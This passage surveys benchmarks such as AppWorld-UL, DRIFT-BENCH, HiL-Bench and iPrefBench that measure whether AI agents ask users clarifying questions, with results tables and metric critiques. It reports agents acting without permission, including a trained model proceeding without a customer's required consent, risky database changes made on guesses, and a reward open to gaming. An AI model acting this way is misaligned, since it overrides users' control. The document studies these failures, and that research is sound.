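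In the approval example, the user has already said when to check. The agent only has to notice that the amounts differ, so the task doesn't show whether it would recognise a risky purchase without that instruction.

The agent contacts the user by calling a messaging function. A language model playing the user then compares the message with the questions in K and writes down which pair, if any, it matches. The wording can differ, and the message doesn't have to be a question. For example, if the agent reports that the email address doesn't exist, the user can provide the correct one. When a message matches, the user gives the stored answer in its own words. Otherwise, it tells the agent to "Find/Decide it yourself", ask something else or give more details.

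Some tasks also list questions the agent shouldn't ask. In one, the coffee makers that fit the request are cheap enough that the agent can buy one without approval. If it asks anyway, the user says it didn't need to.

Because the simulated user identifies the matching pair, a program can record which of the expected questions the agent asked. Chen and colleagues use this record in their main measure, interactive task goal completion (I-TGC). An attempt counts as a success only if it passes every test in E and the agent asked all the required questions in K. Extra questions don't lower the score. To check that each task was solvable, they ran a program with the correct steps and the stored answers and confirmed that it passed the tests.

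Of the benchmark's 516 tasks, 306 contain one of the three situations and 210 combine two or three. In one combined task, the user wants to return recent Amazon purchases and, when the agent asks which ones, mistakenly says the last 32 orders. The agent has to point out that there aren't that many before the user corrects the number to four. It then has to check with the user about two gift-wrapped items, and the user decides to keep one.

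### Results on AppWorld-UL

Chen and colleagues tested each model as a code agent, which writes short programs that use the apps. They also tested most of the models as function-calling agents, which call the apps' functions directly. The table shows I-TGC for some of the agents in July 2026.

| Agent | Underspecified | Infeasible | Needs approval | Combined | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
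| Claude Opus 4.7, code | 50.0% | 61.8% | 60.8% | 35.7% | 48.6% |
| GPT-5.5, code | 38.2% | 61.8% | 58.8% | 25.7% | 41.8% |
| GLM 5.1, code | 36.3% | 51.0% | 66.7% | 20.9% | 38.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, function calling | 33.3% | 25.5% | 36.3% | 20.9% | 27.3% |

Opus 4.7 had the best overall result, but its score fell by 21 points when it called functions directly, so the scores depend heavily on the software around the model. They also depend on the prompt. The code agent's prompt begins by telling it to complete the user's tasks "fully autonomously", but later tells it to ask for help whenever it can't tell which of several ways to complete a task is right, such as when choosing between pairs of Nike shoes. Some agents may have failed to ask because of this conflict, although the later instruction is much more specific. By December 2026, newer models had replaced Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

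To find out how much of the difficulty came from dealing with the user, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 as a code agent under two more conditions. In one, the agent's prompt included everything in K from the start. In the other, the user refused to provide any information.

| Tasks | Agent must ask | Told everything at the start | User withholds everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified | 38.2% | 83.3% | 24.5% |
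| Infeasible | 61.8% | 80.4% | 8.8% |
| Needs approval | 58.8% | 76.5% | 22.6% |
| Combined | 25.7% | 75.2% | 4.3% |
| All | 41.8% | 78.1% | 12.8% |

GPT-5.5 succeeded 78.1% of the time once it had the information and 12.8% of the time without any. The low figure for infeasible tasks makes sense, since an agent can't easily guess a new email address, though it has a better chance of picking the right workout note.

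Combining situations barely affected GPT-5.5's score when it had all the answers, but lowered it to 25.7% when it had to ask for them. The extra difficulty therefore came mostly from dealing with the user. The list of questions and answers also shows that there are two workout notes or that an address is wrong, so an agent that has it doesn't need to notice the problem or ask about it. This makes it unclear which part of dealing with the user was hardest.

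The last two columns use task goal completion (TGC), which requires only that the attempt pass the tests. Asking is pointless in those conditions because the agent either already has the answers or has a user who won't give them. The first column is stricter because a lucky guess doesn't count unless the agent also asked. Part of the 36-point gap between 41.8% and 78.1% could therefore come from the change of measure. Chen and colleagues report that agents had asked every expected question on the tasks they completed, which would make this effect negligible. But if the researchers used the stricter measure to decide which tasks were completed, that result would be true by definition and wouldn't show that the effect is small.

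Even with all the answers, GPT-5.5 scored below the 85.3% it achieved on the original AppWorld tasks. Chen and colleagues suggest that some of their changes added steps, and that agents had more trouble using information split between the instruction and a separate list.

They also describe five common ways agents failed, without saying how often each occurred. With the two workout notes, an agent might send the first without noticing the second. It might notice both but invent a reason to choose one. It might ask a question too vague for the user to answer. It might get the right answer but forget another part of the request, such as attaching the note to the email but never sending it. Or it might ask two questions in one message and apply an answer to the wrong one. In the first two cases the agent never contacts the user, so a more helpful user would make no difference.

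### What a fixed list leaves out

The main advantage of a knowledge-bounded user is that researchers can usually tell whether the agent or the simulated user caused a failure. Chen and colleagues checked 312 of the user's replies and found only four errors, so if an agent sends Chad the wrong note without asking, the agent is almost certainly at fault. In τ-bench, someone would have to read the conversation to find out what the customer had said.

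The simulated user is unusually easy to talk to in some ways. The model that plays it is given the expected question, so it can understand a clumsy message that would confuse a person. Its answers can also be more helpful than the question warranted. In an example from the simulated user's prompt, the agent says that the shop doesn't have two white T-shirts in stock and asks how to proceed. The user replies with three other colours in order of preference, whereas many customers would first ask what else was available.

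In other ways, the simulated user is less helpful than a person. If an agent asks a sensible question that the designers didn't anticipate, such as whether to send an email now or in the morning, the simulated user tells it to decide for itself. Chen and colleagues designed the tests so that legitimate extra questions don't affect the result, but the agent still doesn't get an answer that a real user could easily give.

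The bigger limitation for studying recovery is that the user in AppWorld-UL speaks only when the agent messages it, and is prompted to answer questions but not ask any. If an agent emails the wrong note and ends the task, the agent never finds out. In τ-bench, the customer can object when the agent says it is returning the wrong shirt. AppWorld-UL is therefore a good test of whether agents prevent misunderstandings by asking, but it shows little about whether they can repair a misunderstanding after acting on it.

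A knowledge-bounded user also doesn't forget what it said earlier, misread a question or change its mind after seeing the options, unless a designer writes that into the task, as with the customer with 32 orders. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) includes users who give wrong information and correct it later, and others who change their goal partway through. Researchers know in advance what the mistake is and when the correction should come, so they can still tell whether the agent or the user was at fault, but the agent faces only mistakes that a designer thought of.

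## Simulated users who are vague, hurried or unhelpful

When an agent asks "Which shirt?", a cooperative simulated user names the shirt and clears up the misunderstanding. A real customer might reply "the one that doesn't fit", tell the agent to choose, or ignore the question and complain about the delivery. The agent then has to interpret the reply, ask again in different words, or decide that it won't learn any more. Tests with only helpful users don't measure how well agents handle such replies, so they can make agents look better at recovery than they are.

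### Faulty instructions and five personas

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT-BENCH*, combine faulty instructions with users of different temperaments. In 200 of the benchmark's 350 tasks, the agent works in a database or a Linux system, where it can look around before acting, for example by listing a table's columns. In the other 150, it calls web services through their APIs and sees only what they return. Bao and colleagues kept only tasks that at least two of three older models could solve with the original instruction. A language model then rewrote each instruction to introduce one of four faults:

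| Fault | Original question | Faulty version |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | How many nations won no silver medals? | The same question after a remark about tech stocks |
| Premise | How many award-winning films match a description? | The films must come from a festival that never existed |
| Parameter | How often did Brazil score in the game on November 6th? | The date is missing |
| Expression | What are the notes when the method is "decision"? | What are the notes "when deciding methods"? |

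The model is prompted to create faults that an agent can't overcome without asking. But the medals question is still complete, so a sensible agent would just answer it. Bao and colleagues don't describe using trial runs like those in LHAW to separate harmful changes from harmless ones.

The agent can contact the user in five ways. Suppose the user wants to delete a project file that doesn't exist. The agent can report the problem (Report_Blocker), suggest a file with a similar name (Propose_Solution), or ask for a yes or no before deleting that file (Confirm_Risk). It can also list several files for the user to choose from (Disambiguate) or ask for a missing detail, such as which folder to search (Ask_Parameter).

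A second language model plays the user, with one of five personas that Bao and colleagues took from a 1995 psychological scale of decision-making styles. The rational user is a methodical financial analyst, the intuitive user is a graphic designer who trusts instinct, and the dependent user is a junior accountant who wants guidance. The avoidant user is a marketing coordinator who dislikes committing to anything, and the spontaneous user is an impulsive social media manager. All five know both the original request and the faulty version, and are instructed to guide the agent towards the original without inventing anything.

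### What the faults cost and what questions recovered

Bao and colleagues measure the loss from a fault, with no questions allowed, as a share of the original score:

performance degradation = 1 − (score with the fault ÷ score with the original instruction)

GPT-5.2 solved 91.0% of the database and Linux tasks with the original instruction and 46.3% when a parameter was missing, a degradation of 49%. Clarification gain is the average change when the agent may ask questions:

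G = (1 / |T|) × Σ [M_clar(t) − M_noclar(t)]

T is the set of faulty tasks, and M is the result on task t, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. The table averages the scores of all seven models. Newer models had replaced them by December 2026.

| Tasks | Fault | Original instruction | Fault, no questions | Fault, questions allowed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database and Linux | Intention | 84.2% | 47.6% | 56.5% | +8.8 |
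| | Premise | 84.2% | 49.9% | 59.3% | +9.5 |
| | Parameter | 84.2% | 41.2% | 60.3% | +19.1 |
| | Expression | 84.2% | 45.8% | 61.2% | +15.4 |
| API | Intention | 69.7% | 56.4% | 38.2% | −18.2 |
| | Premise | 69.7% | 45.2% | 29.3% | −15.9 |
| | Parameter | 69.7% | 54.7% | 33.0% | −21.6 |
| | Expression | 69.7% | 64.0% | 38.9% | −25.1 |

Bao and colleagues report two sets of GPT-5.2 scores for the database and Linux tasks. The averages here use the set that matches their other results. Using the other set would change the gains by about a point at most.

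The published overall loss is about 40%, but the two kinds of task differ too much for one figure to describe both. Average degradation was about 45% on the database and Linux tasks and 20% on the API tasks. The published API averages are slightly too high because they include some improvements as losses. Three models did better with the badly worded API requests than with the originals, so the average degradation for expression faults should be about 7%, not the published 13%.

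On the database and Linux tasks, asking questions helped agents most when a parameter was missing, probably because an agent that notices a missing date, for example, can ask for it and get a short answer. Even then, questions recovered less than half of the performance lost to the missing parameter.

### Why questions seemed to hurt on the API tasks

Bao and colleagues suggest that questions and answers, on top of long API descriptions, overload the agent's context and distract it from filling in the API call correctly, but their own results don't fit this explanation well.

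Three of the seven models account for nearly all of the drop in scores when models could ask questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average API score fell from 51% to 3%, Llama 4's from 59% to 5%, and Qwen3's from 61% to 26%. The other four lost about one point on average. Long conversations are unlikely to explain the large drops, because those three models had the shortest failed attempts. Llama 4's lasted about one round or less, and Gemini's about three. GPT-5.2's failed attempts lasted about six rounds, yet its average score rose slightly.

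Bao and colleagues also compare pairs of attempts at the same task, which suggest other causes. In one pair, the agent wrote a valid API call when it couldn't ask questions, but repeatedly mismatched braces and left out quotation marks when it could. In another, a service returned no results. The agent that couldn't ask questions moved on to the next part of the task and succeeded. The one that could ask gave up immediately, before it had asked anything, so dialogue couldn't have overloaded it.

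Scores as low as 3% look more like a problem with the output format, perhaps because the instructions for asking questions interfered with those for calling an API. Counting invalid API calls with and without the option to ask would test this. Until then, the API results show that adding a way to ask can make some agents fail, but not that talking to the user harms their performance.

### Acting before asking

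The safe action rate measures whether agents wait to take risky actions until they have asked for clarification. For each task in which a high-risk tool is available or used, let t_risk be the time of the agent's first high-risk call and t_clar the time of its first effective clarification. Either time is infinite if the event never happens.

SAR = share of these tasks where t_risk ≥ t_clar or t_risk = ∞

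The headline figure in *DRIFT-BENCH*, that agents took high-risk actions without clarifying in 70% of cases, covers only two of the four faults and one of the two environments. On the database and Linux tasks, the rate was nearly 60% for intention faults and about 29% for premise and parameter faults. In its plain-language summary for ICML, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, *DRIFT-BENCH* states more mildly that agents "sometimes take risky actions".

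It is also hard to tell how risky these actions were, because Bao and colleagues don't list the high-risk tools. Many of the tasks only require looking up information in a table. If every database command counted as high-risk, an agent that looked at the table before asking a question would score 0, even though looking first is often the best way to find out what to ask.

The paper includes one clearly harmful action. A user asked for a "sensible" value in rows that were "adequately related". DeepSeek V3 noted that the request was ambiguous, then changed the database by matching rows that happened to have the same number of games played. But the agent was being tested in a condition where it couldn't ask questions, so it could only have refused or guessed.

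### What the personas changed

The persona scores, again averaged over the seven models, are surprisingly close:

| Persona | Replies the prompt asks for | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | Quick and energetic, pushing for immediate action | 70.1% |
| Intuitive | Quick, based on instinct | 69.8% |
| Rational | Professional and direct | 67.3% |
| Dependent | Unsure, asking for guidance | 65.1% |
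| Avoidant | Vague, avoiding specific answers | 56.6% |

The five scores average about 66%, which is higher than the average for either environment when the agent could ask questions. So they probably cover only some of the attempts, perhaps those in which the agent asked something.

The hurried user was the easiest for agents. It is instructed to reply quickly but has no instruction to skip questions or leave, as a person in a hurry might. Only the avoidant user is instructed to withhold specific answers, and agents' overall score with it was at least eight points lower than with any other user. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B, however, did worse with the dependent user, who may ask the agent to answer its own question.

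Missing information also mattered most in *InteractWeb-Bench* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark where agents build websites. It contains 101 website requests, each rewritten for four personas. The minimalist leaves out details such as colours and layout, the rambler buries the request in irrelevant chat, the intuitive user replaces technical terms with metaphors, and the conflicting user makes incompatible demands. Across nine models in April 2026, average task completion was 44% with the rambler, 32% with both the intuitive and conflicting users, and 23% with the minimalist.

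These are effectively differences between opening messages. The simulated user answers questions in character, but agents asked only 0.01 to 0.94 questions per task on average. Qwen3.6-Plus had the highest overall score, 38.8%, and asked about one question per hundred tasks. GPT-4.1-mini asked the most and scored 29.4%, so asking more questions was not enough to build the right website.

An agent also has to decide when to stop asking questions if a user refuses to answer. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 6,120 pre-written conversations and no tools. The model has to decide whether to ask another question or answer. The six simulated user personas differ in what they disclose. The correct decision after a precise reply or a refusal is generally to answer, while vague, off-topic, contradictory and factually wrong replies call for another question.

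Across ten models, average accuracy was 77% with the vague user, 66% with the precise user and 44% with the user who refuses. Models probably did better with the vague user than with the precise one because many of them habitually ask another question, which happens to be correct for four of the six personas. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95% with vague users and 37% with precise ones. Qwen-2.5-7B, which usually answered straight away, scored 37% with vague users and 97% with precise ones.

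An agent with tools can't always treat a refusal this way. If a customer won't say which shirt to return, the agent can safely answer a general question about returns, but sending back one of the shirts could do harm.

### A kind of person or a style of wording

In *DRIFT-BENCH*, two annotators tried to identify the persona behind each of 198 replies, and were right 87% and 81% of the time. The personas therefore sound different, but this doesn't show that an impulsive person would answer an agent's questions as the spontaneous persona does. The 1995 scale describes how people make decisions, and *DRIFT-BENCH* offers no evidence that it predicts what people tell an agent or how long they put up with its questions.

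Describing a behaviour in a prompt may also have little effect on what the simulated user does. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) studied simulated users who request impossible services, chat about other subjects, lose patience or send incomplete messages. It compared a user whose prompt only described these behaviours with one that had extra programs to produce them. For example, one program checks whether the agent has ignored the user's small talk and, if so, makes the user complain. Another tracks which facts the user has provided.

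With cooperative users, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in about 93% of booking tasks in either set-up. When Shim and colleagues combined the difficult behaviours in pairs, average success fell to 88% if the behaviours were only in the prompt and to 81% if programs produced them, although one of the six pairs was slightly harder with the prompt alone. Nine annotators compared the two versions side by side and judged the one with the extra programs more realistic about 70% of the time.

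Shim and colleagues discard any conversation in which the user failed to provide all the necessary information, but difficult behaviour alone can still make the agent fail. Chatting about other subjects lowered success the most, by 29% on average relative to cooperative users. In InteractWeb-Bench, the rambling user was the easiest of the four for agents to handle, but its chatter came mostly in the opening message. Shim and colleagues' user kept digressing and complained when ignored, while the agent had only 30 steps to finish.

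Impatience barely affected GPT-4.1-mini, which scored 45.5% on τ-bench with cooperative users and 45.1% with impatient ones. Weaker models' scores fell more, possibly because they used up steps apologizing.

A persona can change the simulated user's wording, the facts it provides or how it reacts to an unsatisfactory response. A persona that changes only the wording mostly tests whether agents understand different phrasings of the same request. To represent a kind of person, it would also need to reproduce what such people leave out and when they give up. Researchers can check this only by comparing the simulated user with real ones.

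### Training agents with less forthcoming users

Asking a simulated user to be vaguer can change its goals and behaviour as well as the information it provides. *Not Every User Says It All* (October 2026), by four of the six researchers behind *DRIFT-BENCH*, avoids this by leaving the simulated user unchanged and hiding parts of its replies from the agent. A program replaces sentences after the opening message with "[inaudible]" at a chosen rate. The simulated user is not shown which sentences were replaced.

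They trained small models by reinforcement learning, with either complete or masked replies, then tested each with both. If agents learn to cope with the users they meet in training, those trained with masked replies should do better when replies are masked. The results for Qwen3.5-4B were:

| Training | τ²-bench retail, complete replies | τ²-bench retail, 40% masked | ToolWOZ bookings, complete replies | ToolWOZ bookings, 40% masked |
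|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| Complete replies | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| 40% masked | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

Training with masked replies brought no clear benefit. Mixing complete and masked conversations, or gradually increasing the masking, didn't improve results by more than the variation between runs. Telling the agent to ask more didn't help either. A prompt that warned of incomplete replies made agents ask five times as often after a masked message, but changed success by less than two points.

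Timing seems to matter more than the number of questions. The researchers took 150 conversations in which masking appeared to have hidden something important, and continued each from that point in several ways. Restoring the missing text raised success by 11 points. A single request to repeat it recovered 41% of that gain, while asking after every masked message recovered only 12%. A later audit found labelling errors in 45 of the conversations. In the other 105, a single request recovered 25%.

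The usual training method, GRPO, makes it hard for an agent to learn when to ask. It compares several attempts at a task and gives every turn in an attempt the same credit, so a useful question in a failed conversation counts against the agent as much as the mistake that caused the failure. The researchers' alternative, STAGPO, has the agent note what the task requires, what is missing and what it has tried. A program uses these notes to find turns from different attempts that reached the same situation, then adjusts the credit:

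credit for a turn = credit for the attempt + (discounted result − average discounted result in that situation) ÷ spread of results for the task

The discount favours turns that lead to success sooner. In the researchers' worked example, three attempts to book a restaurant reach a point where the day is missing. The agent asks for the day in two of them and succeeds, but in the third it tries to book without it and fails. GRPO gives every turn of the failed attempt a credit of −1. STAGPO lowers the credit for the premature booking to −2.09, because the other attempts did better from the same position.

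With 40% of replies masked, STAGPO raised Qwen3.5-4B's success on ToolWOZ from 74.8% to 81.5%, although each figure comes from one training run. Most of that gain didn't depend on masking replies during training, since the same model trained by STAGPO with complete replies scored 80.8% when tested with masked ones. On τ²-bench, STAGPO's advantage for this model was within the noise.

Training also taught agents to act without permission. The shop's policy requires the customer's agreement before any change, but the training reward depends only on the final database. When masking hid the customer's "yes", the untrained Qwen3.5-4B asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18% of the time. After training with complete replies, it went ahead 78% of the time. An agent has little reason to wait for an answer when a cooperative user nearly always agrees and the reward doesn't depend on waiting.

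Shim and colleagues had more success with difficult users in training, but they used a different method, training Qwen2.5-3B to imitate successful conversations. Adding difficult users to the examples raised its average success from 78.8% to 86.9%. Most of the improvement came from users who requested impossible services, where success rose from 61.2% to 85.7%. These users still provided every fact the task required, so the agent could succeed by learning to set the impossible request aside. Masking removes facts the agent may need, and learning to ignore distractions can't make up for their absence.

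## Scoring the questions an agent asks

A check of the final database doesn't show whether an agent asked which shirt to return or guessed, and lucky guesses can be common. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng et al., 2026) gave seven agents everyday phone tasks in which only the user knew some of the details, such as the time of a restaurant booking. Kimi K3 asked for 16% of these details but correctly made 39% of the decisions that depended on them. The two percentages weight the tasks slightly differently, but Kimi apparently guessed many of the details, even though the designers tried to choose values that an app wouldn't fill in by default.

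Counting the questions an agent asks isn't enough to score them. An agent that asks a customer fifty questions about returning a shirt will probably ask the right one, but the customer could have returned the shirt without help in the time it took to answer them.

### Recall, precision and Ask-F1

Trinh and colleagues built HiL-Bench, which Scale AI released in April 2026, around a score that covers both what the agent found out and how much it asked. They know which facts are missing from each task, so they can compare the agent's questions with a list of gaps:

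question recall = gaps the agent asked about ÷ gaps in the task

question precision = questions that targeted a gap ÷ all questions asked

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent asks fifty questions, four of which each target a different gap. Its recall is 4/5, or 80%, and its precision is 4/50, or 8%. The ordinary average of the two is 44%, but Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower number and is 14.5% here. An agent that asks one good question and stops also scores badly, with 100% precision, 20% recall and an Ask-F1 of 33%.

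Ask-F1 doesn't always rank agents as a user would. On a task with five gaps, an agent that covers them all in ten questions scores 67%, while one that asks only four questions, each covering a different gap, scores 89%. In HiL-Bench an agent needs the answer to every gap to pass, so only the lower-scoring agent can finish the work. Many users would accept five unnecessary questions to get the work finished.

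### How HiL-Bench hides its gaps

Half of the 300 tasks are coding tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. The other half come from BIRD, a benchmark in which the agent answers English questions by writing SQL database queries. Human annotators put three to five gaps into each task, 1,131 in all. A fact is missing in 42% of the gaps, such as the cutoff for "quick" in a question about "quick pit stops". Another 36% are ambiguous, such as a request for countries in the Middle East, which people would list differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a question about schools in northern California that names schools in the south.

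Every gap in HiL-Bench had to meet seven criteria. It had to be realistic, fit the task well enough that a reasonable engineer might think to ask about it, make the result wrong if the agent ignored it, and have one exact answer. The agent had to be unable to guess that answer, find it in the files or data, or work it out from the answer to another gap. A particular hex colour code qualifies, but port 8080 doesn't, because experienced developers would try it anyway. Trinh and colleagues also ran reference models with no way to ask, and kept a task only if those models passed it at most 5% of the time. A success on HiL-Bench is therefore much better evidence that the agent asked than a success on iPrefBench.

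Many of the gaps appear only once the agent has started work. For example, "overall rating" may seem clear until the agent opens the database and finds seven similar rating columns. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database questions and a way to ask for clarification, but no access to the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. The drop was smallest for contradictions, which an agent can often spot in the question itself. Some of the drop may have another cause, since an agent that can't see the database might use its questions to ask about table names, which aren't on the list.

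The agent asks questions through a tool called ask_human, which uses Llama 3.3 70B to compare each question with the listed gaps. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the stored answer word for word. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". Because the replies are fixed, the same question should get the same reply each time. On questions that people had labelled, 97% of those the model accepted were relevant, and it accepted 91% of the relevant ones. About one relevant question in eleven is therefore rejected, though the agent can rephrase it and try again.

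### Results with and without the answers

The table gives the results from April 2026. The two success columns are pass@3.

| Tasks | Agent | Told everything | Had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 4.5 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% | 6.6 |
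| | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% | 1.7 |
| | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% | 1.0 |
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% | 4.7 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% | 2.7 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% | 1.8 |
| | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% | 1.5 |

The paper's text gives the best scores with questions as 38% and 12%, but a second table in its appendix has the same 39.3% and 9.4% shown here.

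An agent with a recall of 61% can still fail most tasks, because each task requires every answer. If an agent had a 61% chance of asking about each of four gaps, independently, it would ask about all four in about 14% of attempts. With three attempts per task, it would do so at least once on 36% of tasks. Opus 4.6 passed 39% of the database tasks, so missed gaps could account for nearly all of its failures. The same calculation predicts a pass rate below 1% for GPT-5.4, but it passed 17%. It probably asked most of its good questions in a few tasks, although it may also have passed some tasks without all the answers.

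On the coding tasks, Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate of the four models and the lowest Ask-F1. Nearly three-quarters of its questions were off target, but it asked more questions than the others.

Trinh and colleagues had a judge model sort more than 3,600 failed attempts by cause, and found a different pattern for each company's models. The GPT models tended to act confidently on wrong beliefs. In one attempt, GPT-5.4 used a database column called "economic_resilience" even though the notes supplied with the task stated that there was no such column. Letting these models ask questions made little difference, presumably because they seldom noticed that they needed to. Gemini asked the most questions on the database tasks, but they were often too broad to match a specific piece of missing information.

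The finding about Claude has had the most attention. *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a blog post about the benchmark, reports that Claude recognised it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway in 45% of its "alignment failures". That was nine of only 20 failures on database tasks, and Claude had no way to ask in those nine attempts. With ask_human available, it did the same in eight of 20. This is weak evidence of a trait shared by a whole model family, especially as the test included only one Claude model.

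### Training an agent to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, by reinforcement learning. The reward added 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and subtracted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the attempt, it added the share of gaps the agent had found, but nothing directly for solving the task.

Elfeki and colleagues report that Ask-F1 improved by 28 points on database tasks and 17 on coding tasks, and that the pass rate also rose. A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions on coding tasks, and vice versa, so the models had learned something more general than which facts are usually missing from one type of task. But each test used only 30 new tasks, so one more success would raise the pass rate by more than 3 points.

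This reward penalizes needless questions far less than Ask-F1 does. In a task with four gaps, a question that addresses a new gap earns 0.3 at once and 0.25 at the end, while one that doesn't loses 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward whenever the chance of addressing a new gap is above about 15%. The trained model's precision rose anyway, but with longer training the model might learn to earn more reward by asking many needless questions.

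### Newer models and other software

The best models now score well above those in the table. On December 5, 2026, the leaderboard from Trinh and colleagues listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 80%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77%, GPT-6 Astra at 65% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 59%. The leaderboard's measure is unlabeled, but its scores for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex match their pass@3 over both kinds of task. On that basis, the best agents now do about as well by asking questions as the four models from April did when told everything, which was between 77% and 87%.

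Part of the rise in scores may come from a change in the test. Opus 4.6 scores 38% on the leaderboard but 24% in the paper, while GPT-5.4's score is nearly the same in both. The leaderboard page doesn't explain the difference. Even measured from 38%, the improvement is large. But the leaderboard doesn't report precision, so the newer agents may be asking better questions or only more of them.

Scores also depend on the software around the model. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in the coding products that developers use. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, had a pass@3 of 7% with its default settings. When they added a custom question tool and instructions that it must ask or fail the task, it asked 4.7 questions per run instead of 0.5, and its pass@3 rose to 53%. The best instructions they found for Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, raised its pass@3 only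 from 3% to 15%. Claude Code responded more to a rule against inferring answers from existing code. Some of these products discourage questions once the agent has begun writing code, so a low score may reflect a product decision as much as the model's judgment.

### Leaving the user alone

Every HiL-Bench task is missing information, so the benchmark can't show whether an agent would refrain from asking questions when an instruction is complete. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) tested this with 500 GitHub issues. GPT-4o wrote a short version of each issue without most of the detail. Agents received either the full issue or the short one at random, and the researchers recorded whether they asked anything in their first three turns. The prompt encouraged questions at one of three levels, from permission to ask if anything was unclear to a statement that questions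 were critical to success.

| Agent | Accuracy, neutral prompt | Accuracy, moderate | Accuracy, strong | Asked about full issues, strong | Asked about short issues, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 74% | 89% | 3% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 84% | 76% | 36% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% | 57% | 63% | 6% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 57% | 51% | 4% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 47% | 52% | 93% | 94% |
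| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Llama asked questions nearly every time and Qwen never did, yet both scored about 50%. When encouraged to ask, Sonnet 4 became more selective, Sonnet 3.5 questioned users who had already explained everything, and DeepSeek unexpectedly asked less. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have replaced them all.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) defines precision and recall over whole attempts. An attempt counts as positive if the agent asked at least one question, and that positive is correct if the task was underspecified. When half the tasks are underspecified, an agent that always asks has 100% recall and 50% precision, for an F1 of 67%, while one that never asks has an F1 of zero. Both have an accuracy of 50%. An attempt with fifty questions counts the same as an attempt with one, so this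 F1, unlike Ask-F1, doesn't discourage an agent from asking too many questions in one attempt.

Sonnet 4's 89% may overstate its ability, because the short issues look very different from the full ones and an agent could do well by noticing how brief they are. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found in their own comparison that real vague issues more often contain a code snippet or an error message.

A separate experiment measured how much the answers helped by requiring agents to ask questions. Success rates rose by as much as 74% relative to the short issue alone. Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the score it got with the full issue, Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 about 80%, DeepSeek 59% and Llama 54%. Sonnet 4 asked four questions on average and Qwen 3 Coder asked six, but both obtained almost the same amount of new information. The Sonnet models usually read the code first and asked about what they couldn't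 find there, whereas Qwen asked straight away.

Getting the information wasn't enough, however, so a score for an agent's questions is a poor guide to what it does with the answers. Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 learned about the same amount from the user, but Sonnet solved 40% of the issues and Haiku 27%.

### Questions the agent could have answered itself

HiL-Bench calls a question irrelevant if it isn't on the list, without saying why it was unnecessary. In iPrefBench, by Ning and colleagues, a question is unnecessary if the agent could have inferred the answer from the user's history. The agent works on a simulated iPhone with 26 apps and can read 3,051 past activities of its invented owner, Jordan Avery. When Jordan says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the agent can find the restaurant in past reservations, but it has to ask for the time and the size of the party because the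 history contains nothing about tomorrow's dinner. Each missing detail in the 130 tasks is either one the agent can infer from the history or one it can get only by asking.

Recall is the share of ask-only details that the agent requested. Precision is stricter than in HiL-Bench:

precision = different ask-only details requested ÷ all requests, including repeats

An agent that asks about the same gap four times has a precision of 25% by this formula and 100% by HiL-Bench's. This loophole doesn't seem to have affected HiL-Bench's results. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, and 36% of them, or about 2.4, were relevant. It found 59% of the four gaps, which is also about 2.4.

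In October 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 5, carried out 92% of the required actions but completed only 48% of the tasks correctly for Jordan. It requested 44% of the ask-only details, and the other six agents requested 11% to 26%. Sometimes an agent didn't notice there was a decision to make. When a request for a round trip left out the dates, one agent accepted the dates the app had filled in. In other cases the agent noticed the gap and guessed. Qwen3.8-27B often considered in its reasoning whether to ask, then decided not to.

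Ning and colleagues then told two of the agents to look for unresolved details and ask about them before starting. The request counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Agent | Told to ask first | Success | Recall | Precision | Requests | Needless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No | 39.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% | 48 | 19 |
| | Yes | 53.8% | 85.0% | 42.5% | 226 | 130 |
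| Qwen3.8-27B | No | 26.2% | 21.2% | 70.6% | 34 | 10 |
| | Yes | 35.4% | 69.0% | 60.9% | 128 | 50 |

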